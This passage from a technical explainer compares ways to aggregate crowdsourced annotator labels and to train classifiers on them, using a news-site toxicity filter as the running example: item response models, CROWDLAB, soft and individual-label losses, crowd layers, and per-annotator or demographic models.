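a_i is the annotator's ability and b_j the item's difficulty. An annotator with ability 1 is right 73% of the time on an item of difficulty 0 and 50% of the time on an item of difficulty 1. A two-parameter version multiplies a_i − b_j by a number for each item, its discrimination, which controls how sharply success depends on ability. A three-parameter version adds a floor for lucky guesses.

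Item response models are normally fitted to tests whose right answers are known. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) fits them without known answers. The procedure starts from the majority vote and alternates, much like EM, between computing the probability of each true label and updating the annotators' abilities and the items' difficulties. An older model called GLAD also infers difficulty without known answers, but it multiplies ability by an item factor instead of subtracting difficulty from ability. In GLAD, a competent annotator's chance of correctly choosing between two answers falls towards 50% as items get harder. In the subtractive model, with two answers and no guessing floor, an annotator with ability 1 is right only 27% of the time on an item of difficulty 2, so their vote is evidence against the answer they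 chose. This suits trick questions, where most people choose the same wrong answer, but it can also overturn a correct majority if the difficulty estimate is poor.

The researchers also built a version that combines item difficulty with a confusion matrix for each annotator. They tested the models on six datasets with separately confirmed answers. The table gives some of the F1 scores, which combine the share of each class's items that a method finds with how often it is right when it names that class.

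| Dataset | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | Difficulty only (one-parameter) | Difficulty and confusion matrix (two-parameter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike animals (Dopanim) | 5.0 | 0.812 | 0.843 | 0.825 | 0.844 |
| Music genres | 4.2 | 0.694 | 0.771 | 0.796 | 0.794 |
| Film reviews | 5.6 | 0.889 | 0.915 | 0.918 | 0.916 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 10.0 | 0.917 | 0.929 | 0.919 | 0.931 |
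| Small photographs (CIFAR10H) | 51.4 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10N) | 3.0 | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.912 | 0.915 |

Modelling the annotators helped most on the music dataset, where their skill varied widely, and hardly at all on the photographs with 51 labels each, where counting votes was already enough. Confusion matrices helped on the animal dataset because people mix up particular pairs of species. The best F1 on four of the six datasets came from an item response model, but the lead over the best older method was never more than 0.004. The argument for using these models is that they did reasonably well on all six datasets.

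Wullschleger and colleagues also compared the fitted annotator abilities with those from models that were given the correct answers. The two matched closely on every dataset except CIFAR10N. The estimates of item difficulty were less reliable, and those of discrimination and the guessing floor were less reliable still. A team can probably use such a model to rank its annotators, but the model's difficulty estimates call for more caution.

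### Annotators with few labels

A confusion matrix for ten classes has 90 free numbers, and 30 labels from one annotator are too few to estimate them. An annotator who has labelled three images, all correctly, will appear perfect, and the log-odds formula gives infinite weight to an accuracy of 1. Signs of too little data are entries of exactly 0 or 1 in the fitted matrices, estimates that change sharply after a few new labels, and poor predictions of labels held back from fitting. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) also identifies datasets with three or fewer labels per item as difficult, which may be why Dawid and Skene's model did slightly worse than majority vote on CIFAR10N.

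The usual remedy is to use information from the other annotators. Suppose annotators are about 80% accurate on average, and we count this as ten earlier labels, eight of them correct. The newcomer with three correct labels then has an estimated accuracy of 11/13, or 0.85. After 300 labels, the ten imaginary ones hardly affect the estimate. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and a hierarchical model estimates from the data how strongly to pull each annotator's estimate towards the average.

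Paun and colleagues tested how well different degrees of pooling predicted held-out labels. On the word-meaning data, partial pooling predicted best, with a log probability of −0.63 per item, compared with −0.75 for one confusion matrix shared by all annotators and −1.19 for a separate matrix for each annotator. These annotators were so alike that the separate matrices mostly fitted noise.

But pooling hurt on the language game, where partial pooling reached an accuracy of 0.89, against 0.94 for separate matrices. The researchers attribute this to the model assuming one population of players when there were two, a few experts and many weaker players. Pooling pulled the estimates for the experts towards the average, which hid how much better they were. Two humps in a histogram of estimated accuracies would suggest this problem, and a model with two groups might then do better.

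### Using the text as well as the labels

The models so far don't use the text of the comment. If a comment has only one label but closely resembles fifty that clearly broke the rules, the resemblance is also evidence that it broke them.

Raykar and colleagues built this into EM. They replaced p_c, the share of toxic comments, with a classifier's probability that each comment is toxic. The expectation step combines that probability with the annotators' labels, and the maximisation step retrains the classifier on the result and updates the error rates. Later neural networks learn annotators' confusion matrices in an extra "crowd layer".

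To test the method, the researchers simulated five radiologists, two experts and three novices, labelling 2,115 mammogram regions already diagnosed by biopsy. They measured the classifier's area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that it ranks a cancerous region above a benign one. The classifier scored 0.913 with joint training, 0.882 when trained on majority votes and 0.915 when trained on the biopsy results. In a separate run, joint training scored 0.905, and estimating the labels before training the classifier scored 0.884.

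This comparison is favourable to joint training because the simulated readers made errors in exactly the way the model assumes, and these scores come from the training data. A smaller test gives better evidence, though it covers only 75 breast MRI lesions. It used real labels from four radiologists and scored each lesion with a classifier that had not trained on it. The areas under the ROC curve were 0.879 for joint training, 0.828 for training on the majority vote and 0.909 for training on the biopsy results.

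A poor classifier can also drag the labels towards its own mistakes. Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller, of the data-quality company Cleanlab, address this in a simpler method that needs no repeated rounds. As Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, describe it, the method takes any trained classifier and averages its prediction with the annotators' labels:

p(c) = [w_M p_M(c) + Σ_i w_i p_i(c)] / [w_M + Σ_i w_i].

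Here p_M(c) is the classifier's probability for class c, made without training on that item. The method turns each annotator's label into a probability as well. The chosen class gets P, the average rate at which annotators match the majority, and the other classes share the rest equally. Annotator i's weight is

w_i = 1 − (1 − s_i)/(1 − B),

where s_i is how often that person agrees with others on the same items, and B is how often the most common label overall matches the majority vote. The classifier's weight w_M uses its own agreement with the majority in place of s_i, multiplied by the square root of the average number of labels per item.

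Suppose always answering "not toxic" matches the majority on 70% of comments, annotators agree with one another 85% of the time, and the classifier matches the majority 88% of the time. Each annotator's weight is then 1 − 0.15/0.3 = 0.5. With an average of 2.25 labels per comment, the classifier's weight is (1 − 0.12/0.3) × 1.5 = 0.9. If P is 0.8, one annotator calls a comment toxic and the classifier gives it a 20% chance of being toxic, the combined probability is

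(0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8)/1.4 = 0.41,

and the consensus label is "not toxic". If three annotators call it toxic, the probability rises to 0.575 and the label changes.

The probability of the chosen label also serves as a quality score, and the site can send the lowest-scoring comments back for more labels. The score is conservative because CROWDLAB averages probabilities, while Dawid and Skene's method multiplies them. With even prior odds, three independent annotators who agree, each with accuracy 0.8, give a probability of 0.98 under Dawid and Skene's method, but CROWDLAB's score can never exceed the larger of P and the classifier's own probability. Some research on handing cases to people also uses CROWDLAB's consensus labels as training targets.

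Goh and colleagues tested CROWDLAB's score on photographs labelled mainly by the least accurate annotators in a larger dataset. With a modest classifier, the 100 majority-vote labels with the lowest scores were about 18 times as likely to be wrong as labels in a random sample, compared with 13 times for Dawid and Skene's model and 6 times for simple agreement. With a stronger classifier, CROWDLAB reached 21 times, but the classifier's own probability did slightly better, at 22. An accurate classifier may be able to find bad labels with little information from the annotators, as long as its confidence is justified on new items.

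### Swapped labels

The likelihood doesn't change if we swap "toxic" and "not toxic" in the hidden labels and swap the rows of every confusion matrix to match, a symmetry statisticians call label switching. For example, annotator accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 fit any table of labels exactly as well as accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 with the hidden labels swapped.

Swapped classes are easy to spot because most annotators appear to be wrong more often than right, or repeated runs give two sets of results with the classes reversed. Starting from the majority vote usually prevents a swap, and Wullschleger and colleagues expect one mainly when more than half the labels are wrong. Paun and colleagues instead matched the classes to a few items with known answers, for example five per class.

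### Shared mistakes

Dependence between annotators is harder to find, because people who make the same mistakes corroborate one another. In the worked example, Ben never contradicted Ana, and the algorithm rated them both as perfect. Suppose Ben had copied Ana's labels. If we delete his labels and run the algorithm again, after three rounds the probability of being toxic drops to 0.03 for comment 3 and 0.30 for comment 5, which changes both decisions.

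Annotators' errors can coincide even when they don't copy each other. Raykar and colleagues concede that their assumption that annotators err independently is not strictly true, since nearly every radiologist recognises an advanced cancer. Misses therefore cluster on subtle cancers, and the model will be too confident when several radiologists agree that a subtle cancer is benign. Modelling the difficulty of each item removes some of this dependence.

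The site can look for the rest by counting how often both annotators in a pair depart from the consensus on the same comment, and comparing that with the count expected if they erred independently at their individual rates. It is better to estimate the consensus without the pair, since their labels may have shaped it. This check can't detect a mistake that everyone makes, such as misreading the policy in the same way. Detecting that requires an outside answer, such as a moderator's ruling or, in medical labeling, a biopsy.

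### A minority with a different standard

The same method can make a group with a coherent view look careless. Suppose eight annotators from one group and two from another label 100 comments. The two groups agree that 30 are toxic and 50 are not. The remaining 20 express contempt for a group of people without naming it, and only the two annotators from the smaller group call them toxic. All ten annotators apply their own standards without error.

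Dawid and Skene's model allows only one true label per comment, so it uses the majority's. It then estimates that the two minority annotators wrongly flag 20 of the 70 non-toxic comments, or 29%, and gives their "toxic" votes less weight on every comment. The model thus treats disagreement as a sign of unreliable annotators, an assumption that Xu and Jurgens identify in all hidden-truth models.

The pattern of errors is more informative than the error rate. Two careless people who each wrongly flagged 29% of the non-toxic comments at random would both flag about 8% of them, or roughly six comments. The minority pair both flagged the same 20, which have a subject in common. But two people who had misunderstood the policy in the same way would also produce identical labels, so the site still has to ask the pair why they flagged these comments, or check a few of the comments against its written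 rule.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) used simulations to test how well existing methods recover each group's answers when groups of annotators disagree. The simulations had 150 annotators, split 80–20 between two groups, and 500 items with five labels each. The groups held opposite views on some items, and some annotators answered at random part of the time. Majority vote, Dawid and Skene's model and three related methods, including MACE, which estimates how often each annotator is spamming, all recovered the majority's answers well, but they got more of the minority's answers wrong as the share of divisive items grew. This is unavoidable when there are two possible answers, because any method that returns the majority's view is wrong for the minority on every divisive item.

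The NUTMEG model still assumes a hidden true label, but a separate one for each group of annotators. It recovered most of the minority's answers without losing much accuracy on the majority's. Its estimates of annotators' reliability also correlated more strongly with their true reliability (0.81) than MACE's did (0.58).

NUTMEG needs enough labels from each group. With 10% random answers and 20% divisive items, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for a minority that made up 30% of annotators. For a minority of 10%, even fifteen labels per item did not reach that accuracy. The site also has to know which groups matter, and the model treats any difference within a group as error, which repeats the original problem on a smaller scale. On real data, labels from NUTMEG improved predictions of how groups rated politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues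 suspect that disagreements about offensiveness did not follow demographic lines.

### When one answer is the right target

A single consensus label makes sense when the question has an answer that doesn't depend on who is asked. A lesion is malignant or benign, and an animal belongs to one species, whatever the annotators think. A detailed written policy also determines the answer in the cases it covers, so a model of annotator errors can correct for people who misapply it.

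Even then, the probability is worth keeping along with the label. Paun and colleagues found that setting aside the items their models labeled with the least certainty raised accuracy on the rest.

The probability that Dawid and Skene's model assigns to a label differs from a soft label, which is the share of annotators who chose it. Suppose 100 people give their personal opinion of "You people never learn" and 60 call it toxic. The soft label is 0.6. If the model rates each person as 60% accurate and starts from even odds, the probability that the comment is "really" toxic is 0.9997, because 20 more people called it toxic than didn't. With 1,000 people, the probability would be even closer to 1, but the share of readers who find the comment toxic would still be about 60%, which is the figure a site needs if it wants to know what its readers think.

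## Training a classifier on all the labels

The news site can train its filter on each comment's consensus label, on its soft label, or on every individual label as a separate example, and the filter learns something different in each case. With the third option, a comment with ten labels appears ten times in the training data.

### Three losses

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy. The loss on one example is −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gave the target label. The loss is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 4.6 when p is 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

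Write f_j(c) for the classifier's probability that item j belongs to class c, ŷ_j for the item's consensus label, s_j(c) for the share of its annotators who chose c, and y_ij for annotator i's label. There are N items and M labels in total, of which K_j belong to item j. The three losses are

consensus label: L_con = −(1/N) Σ_j ln f_j(ŷ_j),

soft label: L_soft = −(1/N) Σ_j Σ_c s_j(c) ln f_j(c),

individual labels: L_ind = −(1/M) Σ_j Σ_i ln f_j(y_ij),

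where the last sum covers only the annotators who labelled item j. Since K_j s_j(c) of them chose class c, we can group their labels by class and rewrite the third loss as

L_ind = −Σ_j (K_j/M) Σ_c s_j(c) ln f_j(c).

If every item has the same number of labels, K_j/M equals 1/N. The second and third losses are then the same function and have the same gradient. (Two training runs may still differ slightly, because the individual labels of one comment end up in different batches.)

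If some comments have more labels than others, the soft loss counts every comment equally, while the individual-label loss counts every label equally. Suppose the filter can't tell two comments apart. One has two labels, both "toxic", and the other has ten, of which four are "toxic". The soft loss pulls the filter towards (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7 for both comments, and the individual-label loss pulls it towards 6/12 = 0.5. If the number of labels varies by chance, the individual-label loss is probably better, because a share based on ten people is more reliable than one based on two. But if the site sent contested comments back for extra labels, the individual-label loss will make the filter fit those comments at the expense of the rest.

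### What the filter learns from each

With two classes, the derivative of an item's loss with respect to the classifier's log-odds is f − t, where f is the classifier's probability of "toxic" and t is the target. If 60% of annotators call a comment toxic, the soft target is 0.6, so the derivative is zero when f reaches 0.6. The consensus target is 1, so the derivative never quite reaches zero and training keeps moving f towards 1. Raising f from 0.6 to 0.99 cuts the consensus loss from 0.51 to 0.01 but increases the soft loss from 0.67 to 1.85.

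A filter also learns from similar comments, whose majority votes may have gone the other way. If 60% of all readers would call each comment of some kind toxic, a majority of five annotators says "toxic" about 68% of the time, and a majority of fifty about 92% of the time (splitting ties evenly). A filter trained on these majority votes will tend to predict 0.68 or 0.92, so collecting more labels per comment makes it more overconfident about what readers think. Soft labels average 0.6 however many annotators there are.

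The differences between these numbers matter only if the site uses the probability itself, for example by sending a moderator every comment with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. If the site only checks whether f is above 0.5, all these numbers give the same result.

Soft labels from a few people are imprecise, and a large network that trains for long enough can memorise each comment's label, including its error. The errors cancel only if the network makes similar predictions for similar comments.

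### When a vote throws away too much

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, worked out what is lost by taking majority votes, using a model simple enough to analyse exactly. Each comment is represented by a list of numbers x, and a true weight vector θ gives it a score, θ·x. Each of m annotators independently answers "toxic" with probability σ(θ·x), where σ is the logistic function. The direction of θ determines which comments fall on the toxic side of the boundary. Its length determines how quickly annotators come to agree as comments get further from the boundary. The researchers compared logistic regression trained on all the labels with logistic regression trained on majority votes, for a large number of comments.

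Training on all the labels recovers both the direction and the length, and the variance of the estimated direction falls as 1/m. Training on votes also recovers the direction, but when the features are normally distributed, the variance falls only as 1/√m and the estimated length grows as √m. Going from 4 labels per item to 100 therefore cuts the variance about 25-fold with all the labels but only about 5-fold with votes, and makes the vote-trained model's log-odds about five times larger.

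This is because a majority vote carries information about the boundary only if it could have gone either way. When the number of annotators, m, is large, only about 1/√m of the comments are that close. For the rest, the majority is almost certain in advance, so a 70–30 comment gets the same label as a 95–5 one.

Voting discards information that a better algorithm can't recover. Cheng and colleagues proved that 1/√m is the best possible rate using only the votes. They also proved that no one can recover the length of θ without knowing how many annotators voted and how their answers depend on the score.

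How much voting hurts the estimate depends on how many comments are close calls. If the share of comments whose probability of "toxic" lies within ε of one half is proportional to ε^β, the variance of the vote-trained estimate falls as m^(−(2−β)/2). When β is near 0, almost every comment is a close call, and voting removes so much noise that the variance falls at nearly the 1/m rate. A β of 1 gives the 1/√m rate above. When β is more than 2, close calls are so rare that extra annotators make the vote-trained estimate worse, because the votes separate the training items almost perfectly and logistic regression becomes unstable.

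Training on majority votes can give a better estimate than training on all the labels when the model of the annotators is wrong, for example because their answers don't follow the logistic curve or each annotator follows a different curve. The mismatch adds an error to the all-labels estimate that more annotators can't average out, so its variance stops falling as m grows, although more items still reduce it. The vote-trained estimate keeps improving at the 1/√m rate, because it only requires that annotators choose the correct side of the boundary more often than not. But its confidence still grows with √m, so votes are the safer choice only for deciding which side a comment is on. A team can instead estimate each annotator's reliability and build it into the loss, which restores the 1/m rate if the estimates are accurate.

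Even the version with different curves assumes that all annotators share one boundary, so it doesn't cover two groups with different standards for what counts as toxic.

The researchers checked their predictions on photographs. For 108 pictures of two similar blue birds, with 39 labels each, training on all the labels gave lower error and better calibration than training on votes. They scored the models against the annotators' answers, not the true species. On the full CIFAR10H dataset, with about 50 labels per photograph, the two methods differed little. Annotators were unanimous on more than 80% of the photographs, so both methods had identical targets for those photographs. A gap appeared when the researchers kept only the 441 photographs on which at most 90% of annotators agreed.

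They also simulated annotators who behaved exactly as the model assumes. As expected, training on all the labels then beat majority vote, Dawid and Skene's model and GLAD. Training on the probabilities from Dawid and Skene's model or GLAD beat training on each method's single most likely label, so a team that has already fitted such a model should probably train on its probabilities.

### Learning the annotators' errors with the classifier

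Training on vote shares gives a careless annotator as much influence as a careful one. Rodrigues and Pereira's crowd layer, from 2018, corrects for this inside the network. As Wullschleger and colleagues describe it, the network has one classifier shared by everyone, followed by a learned confusion matrix for each annotator. With π_i(c, k) again for the probability that annotator i answers k when the truth is c, the predicted probability of that answer on item j is

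o_ij(k) = Σ_c f_j(c) π_i(c, k),

and the loss is −(1/M) Σ_ij ln o_ij(y_ij). Training adjusts the classifier and the matrices together. Afterwards the team removes the matrices and uses f_j alone.

Suppose the filter gives a comment a 90% chance of being toxic, and Carla calls it "not toxic". Without a crowd layer, the loss on her label is −ln 0.1 = 2.3, which pushes the filter hard towards "not toxic". Now suppose the layer has learned that Carla misses half of all toxic comments and never flags a harmless one. It gives her answer a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55, so the loss is 0.6 and pushes the filter much less.

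This makes f_j an estimate of a hidden true label, as in Dawid and Skene's model, so a crowd layer is a poor choice for measuring how a site's readers are divided.

The matrices also need a lot of data. CIFAR10H has 2,571 annotators and ten classes, so a crowd layer has to learn 257,100 entries from only 200 labels per annotator. CoNAL, which Chu and colleagues proposed in 2021, adds one confusion matrix that all annotators share. For each label, an extra network estimates how much the shared matrix explains and how much the annotator's own matrix explains. If nearly everyone confuses the same two species, the shared matrix can learn that from all the labels, and the individual matrices only have to cover personal habits.

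Herde and colleagues' annot-mix (2024) is designed to stop the network memorising wrong labels. It blends pairs of training examples, for instance 70% of one photograph and its annotator with 30% of another photograph and its annotator, and trains the network to predict the two labels blended in the same proportions. This makes a single wrong label harder to memorise, because the network must also give sensible predictions for blends of that example with others.

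### Telling the classifier from the noise

The crowd layer's loss depends only on o_ij, which combines the classifier with the matrices, so quite different combinations can fit the same labels. Suppose the chance that an annotator says "toxic" ranges from 0.2 for the mildest comments to 0.8 for the worst. Perhaps the annotators make no errors, and the classifier's probabilities should range from 0.2 to 0.8. Or perhaps every annotator is wrong 20% of the time, and the classifier's probabilities should range from 0 to 1, since

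o = 0.8f + 0.2(1 − f)

is 0.2 when f is 0 and 0.8 when f is 1. Both explanations give every label exactly the same probability. But for a comment that 74% of annotators call toxic, f is 0.74 under the first and 0.9 under the second, and more labels of the same kind won't settle which is right.

Unanimous comments can rule out the second explanation, because annotators who always flag some comments and never flag others can't have a 20% error rate on every comment of a class. Without such comments, the site needs outside information, such as a moderator's rulings on a sample. The starting point also matters, as it did for Dawid and Skene's model. Wullschleger and colleagues built a similar method that starts from a fitted item response model. They found that using the fitted pattern of each annotator's errors made training unstable, so they spread the errors evenly over the wrong classes.

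### Which target works best in practice

*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 training methods on six datasets in which annotators disagree, using six metrics. According to *When disagreement becomes a signal for AI models* (2026), a summary from MBZUAI, a co-author's university, the tests covered English and Arabic, crowd workers and experts, two model sizes, and tasks with two classes, several classes or several labels at once. One dataset consists of real requests for legal help labelled by practising lawyers.

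Training on individual labels or on soft labels did best across the metrics. The two approaches had similar results, which makes sense because their losses differ only in how they weight items. The methods they beat included several that trained the model directly on new metrics the researchers had designed for data with disagreement. The simpler losses generally scored better even on those metrics. This isn't a universal rule, and MBZUAI describes the best approaches as "usually the simpler ones".

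The new metrics, covered in the later section on scoring, give higher scores to models that match the spread of annotators' answers, so they favour training methods that preserve it. For a site that enforces one policy, the correct answer matters more. To test that case, Wullschleger and colleagues trained classifiers on the six datasets they had used to compare consensus methods, then scored the classifiers against separately confirmed answers. The table gives F1 scores averaged over ten runs.

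| Dataset | Majority vote | Soft labels | Dawid and Skene's probabilities | Crowd layer | CoNAL | annot-mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike animals | 0.798 | 0.790 | 0.819 | 0.708 | 0.805 | 0.814 |
| Music genres | 0.635 | 0.663 | 0.677 | 0.649 | 0.674 | 0.695 |
| Film reviews | 0.688 | 0.707 | 0.695 | 0.705 | 0.709 | 0.714 |
| RTE | 0.682 | 0.691 | 0.680 | 0.687 | 0.694 | 0.691 |
| CIFAR10H | 0.885 | 0.909 | 0.884 | 0.837 | 0.902 | 0.918 |
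| CIFAR10N | 0.914 | 0.921 | 0.905 | 0.917 | 0.927 | 0.931 |

Soft labels beat majority vote on five of the six datasets, including CIFAR10H, by at most 0.028. The majority labels on CIFAR10H were already 99% correct, so soft labels can't have helped much there by fixing wrong answers. They may have helped by showing which photographs look a little like another class.

Annot-mix beat majority vote on all six datasets, by 0.009 to 0.060. The crowd layer did worse than majority vote on the animals and on CIFAR10H, and its scores varied a lot between runs. The researchers didn't tune the settings of any method, and tuning can change such results substantially, so these results are weak evidence against crowd layers in general. The differences on RTE are too small to be meaningful, given standard errors of up to 0.03.

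Better F1 often came with worse calibration. Calibration error is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. On film reviews, it was 0.159 for the crowd layer and 0.042 for majority vote. On CIFAR10N, it was 0.032 for soft labels and 0.013 for majority vote. No method was significantly better than majority vote on both F1 and calibration. One method, which trained on easy items and added harder ones as the classifier improved, came close, but its gain in calibration wasn't significant.

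Wullschleger and colleagues' result seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues' finding that training on all the labels improves calibration because the two groups measured calibration differently. Cheng and colleagues compared the model's probabilities with the annotators' answers, whereas Wullschleger and colleagues compared them with the truth. CIFAR10N's annotators are individually right about 82% of the time, so a model that faithfully reproduces the share of annotators who chose each answer will often give a probability of about 0.8 to answers that are right more than 90% of the time. Such a model is underconfident about what the photographs show, even though it is well calibrated to the annotators' answers.

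*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) suggests that soft labels help more on more ambiguous data. The researchers relabelled two datasets and measured separately any gain from replacing the original label with a new majority label and any further gain from replacing that majority label with a soft one. Models trained on synthetic labels instead of human ones did about 23 to 32% worse when scored against the new human labels.

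### Choosing a target

The site should first decide what the filter's output should represent, such as the share of readers who would call a comment toxic or the probability that the comment breaks a written rule. The number of labels per comment then narrows the choice.

| Labels per item | To predict how people would answer | To predict the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| One | Train on the labels as they are | The same, or a method that models annotators if each has labelled many items |
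| About three to ten | Soft or individual labels, stopping before the network memorises each item's share | Dawid and Skene's probabilities or annot-mix, with majority vote for comparison |
| Dozens | Soft labels | Majority vote if nearly every item is clear, otherwise soft labels too |

These are starting points, since the experiments don't give exact cut-offs. With one label per comment, the consensus, soft and individual labels are all the same, and the only decision is whether to model the annotators. If the number of labels varies between comments, the site also has to choose between counting comments equally and counting labels equally. It should count comments equally if it deliberately collected more labels for contested ones. If it needs to know how particular groups of readers would answer, it needs a model of the annotators rather than one shared output.

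Whichever target the site chooses, it should also train a filter on majority votes and compare the two filters on comments held out of training. If the filter is meant to enforce a rule, the site should check both against a moderator's rulings. If it is meant to predict readers' opinions, the site should collect many labels on each test comment. The site can also use the test comments to check whether the probabilities are too high or too low, and correct them before using them to decide which comments a moderator sees.

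## Predicting how each annotator would answer

A filter trained on soft labels can estimate that 60% of annotators would call "You people never learn" toxic, but not which ones. To identify them, the site needs an annotator model, which predicts how a particular person or group would label an item.

Suppose such a model predicts that most younger readers would object to the comment and most older readers wouldn't. The site can then change how much each group counts without collecting new labels. Poststratification also reweights groups, but only on comments that members of each group have already labelled. An annotator model can also predict how someone would have labelled a comment they never saw, such as Ben's missing label for comment 4 in the label table.

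### A separate output for each annotator

The most direct design gives every annotator an output of their own. A language model serves as a shared encoder, which turns the text of item j into a list of numbers h_j. Annotator i then has a private set of weights W_i and b_i, and the predicted answer is

p_i(y | item j) = softmax(W_i h_j + b_i).

Training minimises the cross-entropy over the filled cells of the label table. A label from Eve updates the encoder and Eve's weights, but not the other annotators' weights. All the labels therefore help the encoder learn what insults look like, but the model learns what Eve counts as an insult only from Eve's labels. Unlike a crowd layer, this design doesn't assume that each item has a true label.

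In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) tested a model that has one output for each annotator. The data were 27,665 social media posts that 18 annotators had labelled as hateful or not, with about three labels per post. A vote among the 18 outputs gave the predicted majority label.

| Model | F1 on the majority label | F1 on individual labels | Training time (minutes) |
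|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier trained on majority votes | 57.3 | – | 20.5 |
| 18 entirely separate models | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| Shared encoder with 18 outputs | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

Separate models did worst at predicting the majority label because each was trained only on the posts its annotator had labeled. Sharing the encoder across annotators solved this problem and added almost no time.

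The spread of the 18 predictions also matched the annotators' actual disagreement better than the ordinary classifier's confidence did. The variance of the predicted answers, which can't exceed 0.25, averaged 0.05 on posts where the predicted majority was right and 0.17 where it was wrong. A site could use this variance to decide which posts a moderator should check.

The design works less well when some annotators have labelled little. In a second dataset, 82 people marked emotions in Reddit posts, and 29 had contributed fewer than 1,000 training labels. Only 1.6% of labels marked fear, so someone with 100 labels would have about two examples of it, and some outputs had no positive examples. With all 82 annotators, the shared model did better than the majority-vote classifier on two of six emotions. With only the 53 who had labelled the most, it did better on four, although the score ranges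 of the two models still largely overlapped.

### A vector for each annotator

A crowdsourced dataset can have thousands of annotators with a few dozen labels each. In that case, it makes more sense to learn an embedding, a short list of numbers, for each annotator and have one shared network combine it with the text. The model then predicts p(y | h_j, e_i), where e_i is annotator i's embedding. Adding an annotator adds one vector instead of an output layer, and what the network learns about one strict annotator can help it predict another's labels.

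Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, used two vectors per person. The annotator embedding is free to take whatever values improve the predictions. The annotation embedding is an average over the other labels that the person has given,

n_i = (1/|K_i|) Σ_k v(y_ik),

where K_i is the set of those other items and v(y) is a learned vector for label y. During training, the average leaves out the item the model is predicting, since including it would give away the answer. The network adds both vectors to its representation of the text, with weights that depend on the text, so a person's habits can matter more for some comments than for others.

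The annotation embedding n_i depends only on how often someone uses each label, so two people who each call a quarter of comments toxic get the same embedding, even if they never flag the same comment. This embedding can therefore capture how strict a person is, but only the annotator embedding can capture what they are strict about.

Across four datasets with more than 50 annotators, the embeddings raised accuracy on individual labels by 4 to 17%. On the emotion data, accuracy rose from 63.0% to 70.0% with one of the language models tested. The gain was smaller on a hate speech dataset with 819 annotators and about 60 labels each, where accuracy rose from 75.1% to 76.7%. Writing the annotator's ID into the text instead cut accuracy on the hate speech data to 64.8%.

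### Demographic attributes

The site could instead give the model each annotator's age, gender, race and education. The model would then need no past labels from an annotator, so it could seemingly predict the answers of anyone who fills in a short survey.

The main objection is the ecological fallacy, which is assuming that what holds for a group on average holds for each member. If women flag more comments than men on average, it doesn't follow that Ana flags more than Dev. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested how much group information adds once a model has individual labels. The researchers took the design with a separate output per annotator and added a layer for each demographic group between the encoder and the outputs. They trained it on toxicity labels from 5,002 people (about 22 each). As a control, they shuffled people among the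 groups while keeping the group sizes similar.

Grouping annotators by their real demographics worked no better than grouping them at random. For women, the average F1 over both classes was 62.2 with no group layers, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled groups. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. Grouping by age, education or sexual orientation made no significant difference either.

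That leaves open whether demographics help when a person's own labels are missing. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied this using 147,297 labels from 2,614 US annotators, who rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating from the text alone, or from the text plus four demographic attributes, an arbitrary ID number, or both.

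When the test texts were new but the annotators had appeared in training, annotator attributes improved predictions a little and annotator IDs improved them much more. Adding attributes to the IDs gave no further gain. When the annotators were new, neither attributes nor IDs gave noticeably better predictions than the text alone.

For familiar annotators, attributes helped mostly when a person's combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data, so the profile worked as an ID. Predictions for people with common profiles improved little or not at all. A test on familiar annotators can therefore make it look as if a demographic model has learned about groups when it has only learned to recognise individuals.

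The evidence is mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues discuss a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographics improved predictions but IDs did worse than the text alone, and they leave the reason open. Group membership may also matter more when a comment is about the group, and most of the toxicity data in the 2023 experiment did not focus on particular groups.

Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, built a model around that idea. It takes a comment x, the annotator's group a and the group t that the comment targets, and forms

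z = h(x) + W_a e_a + W_t e_t,

where e_a and e_t are embeddings of the two groups. One output for the annotator's group and one for the target group each score z, and the model adds their scores. With four racial groups in each role, this takes eight outputs, where a separate output for every pairing would take 16. Some pairings have very few labels, so sharing also gives each output more data.

The site then chooses weights π(a, t), which set how much annotator group a counts when a comment targets group t. In the experiments, the researchers gave all the weight to the targeted group, so the prediction for a comment targeting Black people was the predicted answer of Black annotators. The model reached an F1 of 0.65, averaged over groups, on a hate speech dataset. A model that wrote the annotator's group into the text reached 0.55, and one that used only the target group reached 0.49. The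 gap in recall (the share of toxic comments found) between the best-served and worst-served groups was 0.17, against 0.23 and 0.29 for the other two models. When software predicted the target group, the F1 fell to 0.59, still the best of the three.

These results show that the architecture matters, because the second model was also given the annotator's group and scored ten points lower. They are weaker evidence that demographics matter, since the comparison included neither shuffled groups nor a model of individual annotators. Gupta and colleagues also trained one version on every label and another on each group's majority label, expecting the first to benefit from disagreement within groups. They scored 0.65 and 0.64 respectively, a difference within the variation between runs.

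### Clusters of annotators who agree

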